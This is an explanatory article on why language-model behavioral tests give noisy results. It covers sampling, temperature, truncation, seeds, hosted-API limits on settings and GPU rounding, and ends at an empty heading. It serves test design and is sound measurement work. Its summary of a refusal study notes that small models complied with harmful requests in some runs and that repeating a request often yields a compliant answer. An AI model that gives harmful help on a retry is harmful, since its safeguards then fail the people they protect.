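# Sampling noise, decoding settings and prompt-format sensitivity in language model behavioral tests

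## What a behavioral test measures and why repeated runs disagree

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents on such models, and both they and outside researchers need to know how the models behave. A behavioral test gives a model a situation and records what it does, for example whether it refuses a dangerous request, or whether it keeps a rule or makes an exception. Many of these situations have no correct answer. The test is meant to measure the behavior rate, which is the probability that the model shows the recorded behavior under a stated prompt and settings. It estimates this rate by collecting a finite number of responses and counting how many show the behavior.

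The counts change from run to run because the same model can refuse a request once and comply with the identical request a minute later. Yet evaluation software often assumes that a model gives one fixed output for each input, according to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, instead treats an evaluation as an experiment whose results need the same error analysis as measurements in any other science.

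### An invented example

Suppose that an online shop uses a language model to answer its customers, and that the shop's instructions tell the model to refuse refunds after 30 days. A tester wants to know whether a customer's occupation affects how strictly the model applies the rule. She writes two prompts in which a customer asks for a refund too late. In one the customer is a nurse, in the other a landlord, and the prompts are otherwise identical. She collects ten responses to each. The model makes an exception in 7 of 10 responses for the nurse and in 4 of 10 for the landlord. (Nobody ran this test; the numbers are made up.)

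A scenario is the underlying case, here the late refund request, regardless of the words or layout used to express it. A wording is one particular text of a scenario, so a paraphrase and a version with the shop's rules in a numbered list are both new wordings of the same scenario. A sample is one response generated from one prompt. A matched pair is two prompts that differ only in the feature under test, such as the nurse prompt and the landlord prompt. The paired difference is the behavior rate under one prompt in the pair minus the rate under the other, which the tester estimates as 0.7 − 0.4, or 30 percentage points.

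The difference in counts shows favoritism toward nurses if the two underlying behavior rates are far apart. But the rates could also be equal, with the nurse doing better in her ten responses by chance. Or the gap could be real for this wording and vanish under a paraphrase. The counts alone can't distinguish these possibilities because of how a model produces text.

### How a model produces a response

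Models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. To continue a text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

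p(token i) = exp(score i) / sum of exp(score j) over all tokens j

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work this through for the text "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary cut down to four words. The scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. (A setting called temperature can rescale the scores first.)

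The software then picks one token. It can always take the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding, but more often it draws one at random according to the probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate the draw with their own example of a refund assistant whose next token selects an action. The probabilities are 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a clarifying question and 0.019 for denying the request. Laid end to end in that order, they fill the line from 0 to 1. The software generates a random number in that range and picks the token whose segment contains it. A draw of 0.30 leads to an order lookup and a draw of 0.70 to an escalation, although the prompt, the model and the scores are the same in both runs.

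After each draw, the software appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text. In the textbook example, once "all" has been added, "the" becomes the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.77. Each draw therefore affects all later ones, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. Hydari and Iqbal count about 10^94 possible 20-token sequences for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

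The behavior rate is the total probability of all the paths that end in the recorded behavior. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that replies to a refund request open with "Unfortunately" 60% of the time and with "Thanks" 40% of the time. The model grants the refund in 20% of the replies that open with "Unfortunately" and in 95% of those that open with "Thanks". The behavior rate is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.50. The chance of a refund depends heavily on one early draw, and a tester who reads a single reply sees what follows from only one of the two openings.

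When the whole answer fits in one token, such as "yes" or "no", Miller recommends taking its probability directly from the model, which removes the randomness of sampling. This doesn't work for a free-text reply to a customer, so the tester has to generate responses and count how many show the behavior.

### How a response becomes a data point

Before anyone can count the results, a judge has to label each response. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or a second language model with written criteria. In the refund test, the label is 1 if the response makes an exception and 0 if it does not.

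In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters), 20 times each, varying the temperature and the seed (the number that starts the random generator). Language models then judged each response, given the request, as REFUSE, PARTIAL or COMPLY. One request for harmful instructions produced 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers, so a tester who had collected a single response could have reported any of the three. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. Models of this size are far weaker than today's strongest, so the percentages may not apply to those.

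Part of this instability comes from how partial answers are labeled. When Larsen counted them as compliance, the average share of requests with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 17.8%, and when he counted them as refusals, it fell to 11.4%. In the refund test, a reply might similarly refuse the refund but offer store credit, and the tester should decide beforehand which label that gets. With ten responses per prompt, labeling two such replies differently changes the measured rate by 20 percentage points.

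Judges are also inconsistent, both with each other and with themselves. In Larsen's study, two judge models labeled the same roughly 35,000 responses and agreed on 89.1% of them. Larsen also looked at requests for which a model had written exactly the same text five times. For one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, the judge gave the identical texts different labels in 9 of 154 cases.

### Where the variation comes from

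Six sources of variation matter for a test like the refund example:

- The random draw of tokens can lead two runs of one prompt to different replies.
- Rounding in the server's arithmetic can shift the scores slightly, so that outputs sometimes differ even without a random draw.
- A change of layout, such as other separators, spacing, capitals or list style, alters the tokens that the model reads while the meaning stays the same.
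- A paraphrase puts the same scenario to the model in other words and may have a different behavior rate.
- A different but equally suitable choice of scenarios, say late refunds on shoes instead of headphones, may give a different average.
- A different judge, or the same judge on a second pass, may label the same response differently.

Agents that use tools have more sources of variation between runs. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a fixed seed does not stop a web page or database entry from changing between runs.

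### The standard error of a proportion

The first source, the random draw of tokens, causes sampling noise, which is variation among responses to the same prompt under the same settings. Its size can be calculated.

Let p be the behavior rate, and score each sample 1 if the behavior occurs and 0 if it does not. The average score is p. Variance is the average squared distance from that average. A score of 1 lies 1 − p away from it and occurs with probability p; a score of 0 lies p away and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance of one sample is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent samples divides the variance by n. The square root brings the result back to the scale of the rate itself:

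standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is the typical distance between a test's estimate and the average estimate over unlimited repeats of the test. For p = 0.5 and n = 10, it is √(0.25 / 10) = 0.158, or about 16 percentage points. In about two thirds of ten-response tests, a model that makes an exception exactly half the time will do so in 4, 5 or 6 responses. In the remaining third, it will do so in 3 or fewer, or in 7 or more.

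In practice, testers don't know p, so they use the observed rate instead. This gives a standard error of about 14 points for the nurse's 7 in 10 and about 15 points for the landlord's 4 in 10. The 30-point gap has to be compared with the standard error of the difference between two independently sampled rates, which is larger than either of these.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. At p = 0.5, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 samples and about 1.6 with 1,000.

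The formula is also unreliable at the sample sizes many behavioral tests use. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars of this kind suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but are inadequate for those with fewer than a few hundred. In the extreme case where the model makes an exception in 10 of 10 responses, the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet a model with a true rate of 0.8 produces that result about one time in nine. At n = 10, the 16-point figure is therefore little more than a guide to the order of magnitude.

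### What more samples leave untouched

Running the same prompt more times averages out the randomness in token sampling, the judge's random errors, and any rounding effects that change from run to run. It does not average out the effects of the prompt's layout, wording and scenario, or any consistent bias in the judge, because these stay the same throughout the test.

Miller writes the score on a question as the model's average score on that question plus a random part. The variance of the overall result therefore has one component from the choice of questions and another from the randomness of the answers, and repeated answers shrink only the second. In his example, question difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every answer is right or wrong. Two answers per question instead of one cut the total variance by a third, six cut it by five ninths, and no number of answers can cut it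 by more than two thirds. Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent observations. With ten answers to each of a hundred questions, putting n = 1,000 into the formula gives the wrong standard error.

The choice of questions adds noise even when a model's answers involve no chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that give fixed answers to 100 true-or-false questions, one scoring 50 and the other 52. Another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse the order, since a score near 50 moves by about 5 from one set of questions to the next.

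Whether a test needs more than one prompt depends on the claim the tester wants to make. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. A business that will only use one exact prompt needs only the first kind of claim. A researcher who wants to claim that a model favors nurses is making the second kind, which requires testing more than one wording and more than one scenario.

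The judge model can also introduce error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models label 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, while the wording of the judging prompts accounted for less than 0.5%. The responses stayed fixed, so the small second figure is not evidence that a model under test is insensitive to how a scenario is worded. Differences between judges do matter for the refund test. If one judge model labels all the replies and tends to read sympathy for a nurse as a promise of a refund, a thousand samples per prompt will bring the standard error below 2 points but will not remove that mistake.

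## What temperature, truncation and seeds do to a measured rate

A behavior rate is specific to a prompt and the decoding settings used to turn the model's scores into text. More samples give a better estimate of the rate under those settings, but a tester who changes the settings is estimating a different rate. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens, truncation excludes unlikely tokens, and the seed determines which random numbers the software uses.

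### How temperature rescales the scores

Temperature, written T, divides every score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(score i / T) / sum of exp(score j / T) over all tokens j

At T = 1 this is the plain softmax formula. A temperature below 1 stretches the gaps between the scores, so the likeliest token gains probability at the expense of the others. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats it as an instruction to use greedy decoding. For the textbook example with the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, the probabilities are:

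| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the temperature changes the ratios between token probabilities but not their ranking. If one token is r times as likely as another at T = 1, it is r^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T. For example, a token that is 1.5 times as likely as another at T = 1 is 1.5^5, or about 7.6, times as likely at T = 0.2.

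### Why the difference between two prompts depends on temperature

Suppose the first token of the reply determines whether the shop's model refuses the refund or makes an exception. At T = 1 the model refuses the landlord with probability 0.55 and the nurse with probability 0.45, a difference of 10 percentage points. These numbers are invented, like the others in the refund example. For the landlord, refusal is 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22 times as likely as an exception. At T = 0.2 this ratio is raised to the fifth power, which gives about 2.73, so the probability of refusal is 2.73 / 3.73 = 0.73. The nurse's probability falls to 0.27 by the same calculation, and the difference grows to 46 points. Under greedy decoding the model always refuses the landlord and never refuses the nurse.

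Lower temperatures can also hide a difference between prompts. If a model at T = 1 refuses one prompt with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, refusal is the more likely token for both, so the model always refuses under greedy decoding and the 30-point difference disappears.

| Temperature | Refusal at 0.55 and 0.45 | Difference | Refusal at 0.90 and 0.60 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
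| 1 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 10 points | 0.90 and 0.60 | 30 points |
| 0.5 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 20 points | 0.99 and 0.69 | 30 points |
| 0.2 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 46 points | 1.00 and 0.88 | 12 points |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 and 0 | 100 points | 1 and 1 | 0 points |

The true difference depends on the temperature the shop uses. Customers will experience a 10-point difference if the shop runs the model at T = 1 and a 46-point difference at T = 0.2. A paired difference reported without its temperature is therefore hard to interpret.

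Sampling noise changes too, though by much less in this example. With ten responses, the standard error is about 16 percentage points for a refusal rate of 0.55 and 14 for a rate of 0.73. A tester who lowers the temperature to get cleaner data may see a large, stable gap between nurse and landlord that comes mostly from the temperature.

### Why real responses are less tidy

Most replies depend on more than one token, and temperature affects the choice of each token. In the earlier example, replies open with "Unfortunately" or "Thanks" and grant the refund half the time overall. If one token after the opening decides the refund, the rate falls from 0.50 to 0.35 at T = 0.5 and to 0.12 at T = 0.2. It would stay at 0.50 if it depended on a single choice between two equally likely tokens, since they remain equally likely at any temperature. The rate falls because the model opens with "Unfortunately"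 more often as the temperature drops, and the chance of a refund after that opening falls below its original 20%. Under greedy decoding, the model never grants a refund.

Temperature can reverse which behavior is more common. Suppose a model has three tokens that begin a refusal, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and one that begins an exception, with a probability of 0.40. At T = 1 it refuses 60% of the time. At T = 0.5 the refusal rate falls to 44%. Greedy decoding always makes an exception, because it picks the most likely token at each step, which may not lead to the most likely behavior.

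High temperatures can also make the text itself worse. In his study of refusals, Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance with harmful requests, 3.0%, at the highest temperature he tried. He suggests that the responses may have been too incoherent to count as help. If so, the rate reflects the quality of the writing as well as the model's tendency to refuse.

### What truncation removes

Many programs drop unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p truncation, or nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the fewest top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

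In the textbook example at T = 1, top-k with k = 2 keeps "all" and "the" and raises their probabilities to 0.57 and 0.43. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps three words, since the first two reach only 0.77 and the third brings the total to 0.92. With p = 0.1, only "all" remains, which is the same as greedy decoding. If the software applies temperature first, a lower temperature also shortens the list of words top-p keeps. At T = 0.2, the first two words account for nearly all the probability, so p = 0.9 keeps two words instead of three.

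Truncation matters most for rare behavior. Suppose the model begins its reply to the landlord with a refusing token 96% of the time and a granting token 4% of the time. Top-p with p = 0.95 removes the granting token, so no number of samples will show an exception. If the probabilities for the nurse are 94% and 6%, both tokens survive. The measured difference is then 6 points instead of the true 2, and landlords appear never to get an exception.

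Lowering either temperature or top-p concentrates sampling on likely tokens, and their effects are hard to separate when both change at once. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* recommends changing one or the other but not both.

### A study of refusals at four temperatures

Larsen's study, revised in October 2026, shows how much these settings matter when testing how models respond to harmful requests. Larsen took 876 requests from two public collections used in safety testing, without the added text that attackers use to get past a model's safeguards. He sent each one to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five seeds at each temperature, which produced 70,080 responses. He switched off top-p and top-k, so temperature was the only decoding setting that changed.

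The share of requests with changing labels across all 20 runs, 18% to 28% depending on the model, mixes two effects. Some labels changed because of the random draw and others because temperature had altered the underlying rate. The flip rate within one temperature is easier to interpret. It is the share of requests for which the five runs did not all receive the same label:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
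|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

The average rises at each step, with the largest increase between 0 and 0.3. For Qwen 3 8B it barely changes after that, while for Llama it almost doubles.

Flips at temperature zero come partly from small differences in the server's arithmetic and partly from the judge. Llama wrote the same text under all five seeds for 73.4% of the requests, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. In 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at this temperature, the judge gave identical texts different labels. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably added to its inconsistency.

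A flip rate depends on the number of runs and does not measure sampling noise in the behavior rate. A model that refuses a request 90% of the time and otherwise complies will show at least one flip in 41% of five-run tests and in 88% of twenty-run tests. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs therefore can't be compared directly. The labels also agreed more than one might expect from the flip rates. Across the four models, the most common label for a request covered an average of 97.7% of the five runs at temperature 0 and 94.2% at temperature 1.

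#### How often one response gives the usual label

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how often a smaller number of responses would have led to the same label as the full set. He took the most common label among a request's 20 responses as the reference. A single response matched it 92.5% of the time, the majority of three responses 95.1%, and the majority of ten 97.8%. He then repeated the exercise within each temperature, with the majority of five responses as the reference:

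| Temperature | One response | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Based on these numbers, Larsen recommends one response under greedy decoding, three at low temperature, more at higher temperatures, and ten when pooling across temperatures. The agreement figures are somewhat inflated because each response compared with the reference label also helped determine that label. With only five responses in the reference set, each one is a fifth of it.

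The recommendation also addresses a narrower question than most behavioral tests do. A request that the model refuses 11 times out of 20 gets the same label, "refuse", as one that it refuses all 20 times. Three responses may be enough to find that label, but they are weak evidence of whether the refusal rate is 55% or 100%. The number of responses needed to compare two rates depends on the size of the difference and is usually much larger.

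#### Where the flips occur

The instability was concentrated in borderline requests. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 requests involving copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. He suggests that the models had clear training on self-harm, whereas it is less obvious whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harmful. He assigned these categories afterward by keyword search, so their boundaries are rough.

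Within each model, requests that the model complied with more often were also less stable (rank correlations from −0.47 to −0.70). This is partly arithmetic. The models refused most requests, and a request that a model always refuses is perfectly stable by definition, while one that it answers in 2 of 20 runs is not. The same pattern follows from the standard error formula, since p(1 − p) grows as the compliance rate p rises from 0 toward one half.

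Tests of rules and exceptions deliberately use borderline cases. The late refund is closer to the copyright requests than to the requests every model refuses, so the average flip rates in Larsen's study probably understate the noise in such a test.

#### How far the results carry

The four models are small, and Larsen notes that larger or commercial models may be more or less stable. Five seeds per temperature are enough to detect instability but give only a rough estimate of any one request's refusal rate. Disguised or more elaborate requests might also give different results.

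The labels are another weak point. The two judge models agreed on 89.1% of responses, but both labeled most responses as refusals, so they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.62, meaning the judges achieved 62% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Llama's flip rate across all 20 runs was 32% with one judge and 27.3% with the other. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for the two models that both judges had labeled fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He cautions that this filter may also remove real changes in behavior, so the drop is not a measure of judge error. No human labels were available to show which judge was more accurate.

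### Greedy decoding or repeated samples

Greedy decoding makes a test easier to repeat. A second laboratory can expect nearly the same responses, and the 98.7% agreement in Larsen's study supports this, at least for one small model. A tester who edits a prompt and sees a new outcome also has less reason to blame chance. Collecting only one response per prompt saves money, which can go toward testing more wordings and scenarios.

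But that figure compares greedy responses only with other greedy responses, so it shows that the result is repeatable, not that it matches what users will see at another temperature. If a customer-service model running at T = 1 refuses one group of customers 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, a greedy test can show equal treatment on every run, because refusal is the likelier token for both groups. Adding scenarios helps only if, in some of them, refusal is the likelier token for one group but not the other.

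Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily make the overall average more precise. Miller's example shows this for answers decided by a single token. In it, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. With one answer per question at T = 1, the variance of a question's score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from the random draw. Greedy decoding turns every probability above one half into 1 and every probability below it into 0. This removes the random draw but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, so the total stays the same. At T = 1 the tester could reduce the total by collecting more answers per question, but under greedy decoding repeated answers don't help.

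The argument for sampling repeatedly at the finished product's settings is that users will encounter the model under those settings. This matters especially when a rare response does harm. Larsen examined 454 request-model pairs that had each produced at least one fully compliant answer in 20 runs. He estimated from the share of compliant answers that someone repeating the request would need a median of two attempts to get one. A single refusal, with or without greedy decoding, therefore gives little protection against a user who can repeat the request.

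Repeated sampling takes more compute, and its results carry sampling noise. The tester may also not know the finished product's settings, or the company may change them later. The noise is the smaller problem, because the tester can calculate its size and reduce it with more samples. If the settings are unknown, running the test at two plausible temperatures shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of temperature.

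For most claims about how a model will treat people, repeated samples at deployment settings are therefore a better main result than greedy decoding. Greedy decoding is the right choice when the product will use it, and Larsen recommends low temperatures where safety is critical. Greedy decoding is also useful for checking a test's prompts before the full run.

### What a seed fixes

Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a fixed procedure that starts from a seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. In the refund assistant described by Hydari and Iqbal, a first draw of 0.30 leads to an order lookup, and restarting the generator with the same seed will produce 0.30 again. If the prompt, the settings and the model's scores are also unchanged, the whole response will be the same.

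The seed does not fix the scores. In that example, order lookup covers the line from 0 to 0.637. If a draw falls very close to 0.637, a tiny change in the scores can move the boundary past the draw and select a different action. The model then continues from different text, and the rest of the response may bear little resemblance to the earlier one.

Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* gives an example of how a seed affects output on its Azure cloud service. Three requests for a story about the beginning of the universe, sent to GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.7 without a seed, produced three different openings. With the seed set to 42, the first two responses were identical. The third matched them for two sentences and the first word of the next, then diverged. Microsoft warns that such variation is not uncommon and that longer responses tend to be less repeatable.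 Three requests are only an illustration, but they show that setting a seed on a hosted model may reproduce a response in some runs and not in others.

OpenAI introduced its seed setting in November 2023, together with a field called system_fingerprint that identifies the configuration of its servers. According to OpenAI (2023), the fingerprint changes when the user changes the request settings or when the company updates its infrastructure, which it may do a few times a year. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, the outputs will be "mostly" identical. Researchers can therefore treat a changed fingerprint as a warning that two runs may not be comparable, but they can't rely on a matching fingerprint to guarantee comparability.

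Even a seed that worked perfectly would only reproduce one draw; it would not make the result more representative. A tester who sends the nurse prompt ten times with the same seed may get ten copies of one response, and using n = 10 in the standard-error formula would then be wrong. She needs ten different seeds, which she can record so that others can repeat the test. Reporting only the seed with the most striking result would be cherry-picking.

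Using the same seed for the nurse and the landlord does not remove chance from their comparison. The two prompts lead to different probabilities, so the same random number may select different tokens, after which the responses diverge. Shared random numbers sometimes reduce the noise in a paired difference, depending on how similar the two responses remain.

### Which controls hosted models accept

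Testers who run an open model on their own computers can set all of these controls. But companies that host models decide which settings to accept, and several recent models no longer allow a custom temperature.

According to OpenAI's reference page (May 2026 version), temperature can range from 0 to 2, but support varies, particularly among reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted the error message from one of these. A request to a GPT-5 model with a temperature of 0.2 failed because the model accepted only the default value of 1. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a similar restriction for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, which does not support custom values for temperature or top-p. GPT-6 Astra also doesn't return token probabilities, so testers can't use Miller's method of reading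 the probability of a one-token answer directly. The November entry for its successor, GPT-6.2, doesn't mention temperature, so testers should check what that model accepts before they plan a study around it.

Anthropic has restricted the sampling settings for its Claude models in stages. In August 2025, its *Release Notes* (2025) announced that Claude Opus 4.1 would accept temperature or top-p but not both. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default. The same applies to Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic warns that these settings can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October.

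Some older Claude models still accept the settings. A November 3, 2026 note on watermarks in generated text mentions requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a non-default temperature. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Create a Message* gives a temperature range of 0 to 1, with a default of 1, and warns that results are not fully deterministic even at 0. It lists no seed setting.

The status of OpenAI's seed setting is less clear. In the May 2026 reference, OpenAI still describes it as a beta feature and offers a "best effort" at determinism, with no guarantee. The page marks several other settings as deprecated, meaning that OpenAI plans to drop them, but not the seed. However, a user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports seeing the seed marked as deprecated, and finds no seed setting in Responses, the newer interface that OpenAI recommends for new projects.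 A reply in another thread, *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, also says that the seed works only in the older Chat Completions interface. OpenAI's original guide to the feature, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), now carries a notice that it is archived and may be out of date. A study that needs exact repeatability should not depend on this setting.

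An intermediary may ignore a setting without returning an error. OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many companies, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7, and the request still succeeds. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 there may report results as greedy when the model ran at its default temperature. To check, she can send one request with the same setting directly to the model developer's API and see whether it returns an error. If identical prompts often produce different opening words, that also suggests the setting was ignored, although rounding alone can sometimes cause this.

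Other controls can change a rate without any change in the tester's code. Claude Opus 5.5 always generates reasoning before its answer, and a setting called effort controls how much. *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* from Anthropic explains that requests that omit this setting now run at medium effort, whereas on Claude Opus 5 they ran at high. A tester who sends the same request to both models without setting effort would be comparing two effort levels as well as two models. Effort changes the amount of reasoning but does not make token sampling greedy, so it can't replace temperature.

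A tester can't use greedy decoding on models that accept only the default temperature. She has to collect repeated samples instead, and she can't directly compare the results with older ones obtained at temperature zero. Her records should include the exact model version, the interface, the date, and every setting she sent or left at its default.

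## Why answers still vary at temperature zero

On most servers, the same prompt can produce different text at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding makes no random draw. The differences come from rounding in the arithmetic used to compute the token scores. They are one reason some labels in Larsen's study changed between runs at temperature zero.

### From a rounding error to a different reply

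Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent for the scale. The computer rounds each sum to fit the format, so a total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again after rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

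The formats that models use have the same weakness. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps eight binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The exact sum is 1.0043, but BF16 gives either 1 or 1.0078, the closest numbers it can store, depending on the order of addition. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 binary digits, both orders give the same result. Extra digits make the errors smaller but don't remove them. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

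A language model performs many such additions to compute its token scores. In each layer, it multiplies long lists of numbers in pairs and adds up the products. This usually happens on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with many cores that work in parallel. Small programs called kernels determine which core adds which numbers, and in what order.

The order of addition can depend on how busy the server is. To use the chip efficiently, a server processes requests that arrive at about the same time together in a batch. A large batch contains enough work for every core to compute complete sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so many kernels split each sum across several cores and add the partial results at the end. In the three-digit example, a single core working from the left gets 1,000, but if a second core adds 4 and 4 separately, the total is 1,010. The same request can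 therefore get slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times, even though no information passes between users.

Most of these differences don't change the output because one token is much more probable than the others. Yuan and colleagues measured how much the top token's probability varied when they changed the hardware and batch size. In BF16, the average standard deviation was between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. Individual shifts can be larger. In one example, the model wrote the same text in two runs up to a point where the probabilities differed. In the first run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, so greedy decoding picked "know". In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so it picked "have".

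From there the two texts diverge. If "Unfortunately" and "Thanks" are almost tied as the first word of the shop's reply to the landlord, a tiny shift in the scores can largely decide whether he gets his refund.

### One prompt sent a thousand times

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

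All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which end partway through a sentence about where Feynman was born. Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions at further near ties.

When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the standard kernels with ones whose results don't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is good evidence that the dependence on batch size caused the variation. But the experiment covers only one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 is weak evidence about other prompts. That figure also overstates the variation in meaning. Queens is part of New York City, so a judge checking Feynman's birthplace would accept both versions.

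### How kernels can ignore the batch size

A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives a request exactly the same result whatever else is in the batch. Mathematically, every kernel should be batch-invariant because each request has its own sums, but in practice some are not. Thinking Machines Lab showed this by multiplying a row of numbers by a matrix, once alone and once as part of a block of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed, although repeating either calculation reproduced its result exactly.

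Operations that treat each number separately don't make answers vary. Three kinds of calculation in a model add many numbers together, and each needs its own fix to prevent variation.

Normalization rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, so that the values don't grow or shrink too much from layer to layer. The kernel squares the numbers and adds them up to find their typical size. Each core can handle a whole list when the batch has many tokens, but when there are fewer lists than cores, a fast kernel would split each list among several cores, which changes the order of addition. A batch-invariant kernel keeps each list on a single core and leaves the extra cores idle. This adds little time, because small batches finish quickly anyway.

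Matrix multiplication combines these lists with the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Kernels divide the table of results into square tiles and assign each tile to a core. A table of 1,024 by 1,024 results contains only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy all the cores of a modern GPU, so a fast kernel also splits the sums inside each tile. For small batches, it may also switch to different hardware instructions, which can add numbers in a different order. A batch-invariant kernel uses one tile size and one type of instruction for every batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests, this made matrix multiplication about 20% slower than with NVIDIA's standard library.

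Attention is the step in which the model processes the current token by adding up contributions from earlier ones. The server caches the intermediate results for those earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The order of addition can change if the server processes a long prompt in slices. Suppose the kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens. A prompt of 128 tokens processed all at once fills four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already in the cache and the kernel handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, so it groups the additions differently. A batch-invariant kernel avoids this by putting the new tokens into the cache first, then dividing everything into blocks the same way each time.

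Attention also causes difficulties while the model is writing, when it processes only one new token per request. The sum over the earlier tokens is then almost the only work that can be split among the cores. A standard kernel divides this sum into a number of parts that depends on how many cores it needs to fill, for example four parts of 250 for a text of 1,000 tokens. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the parts instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

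### Numerical precision and hardware

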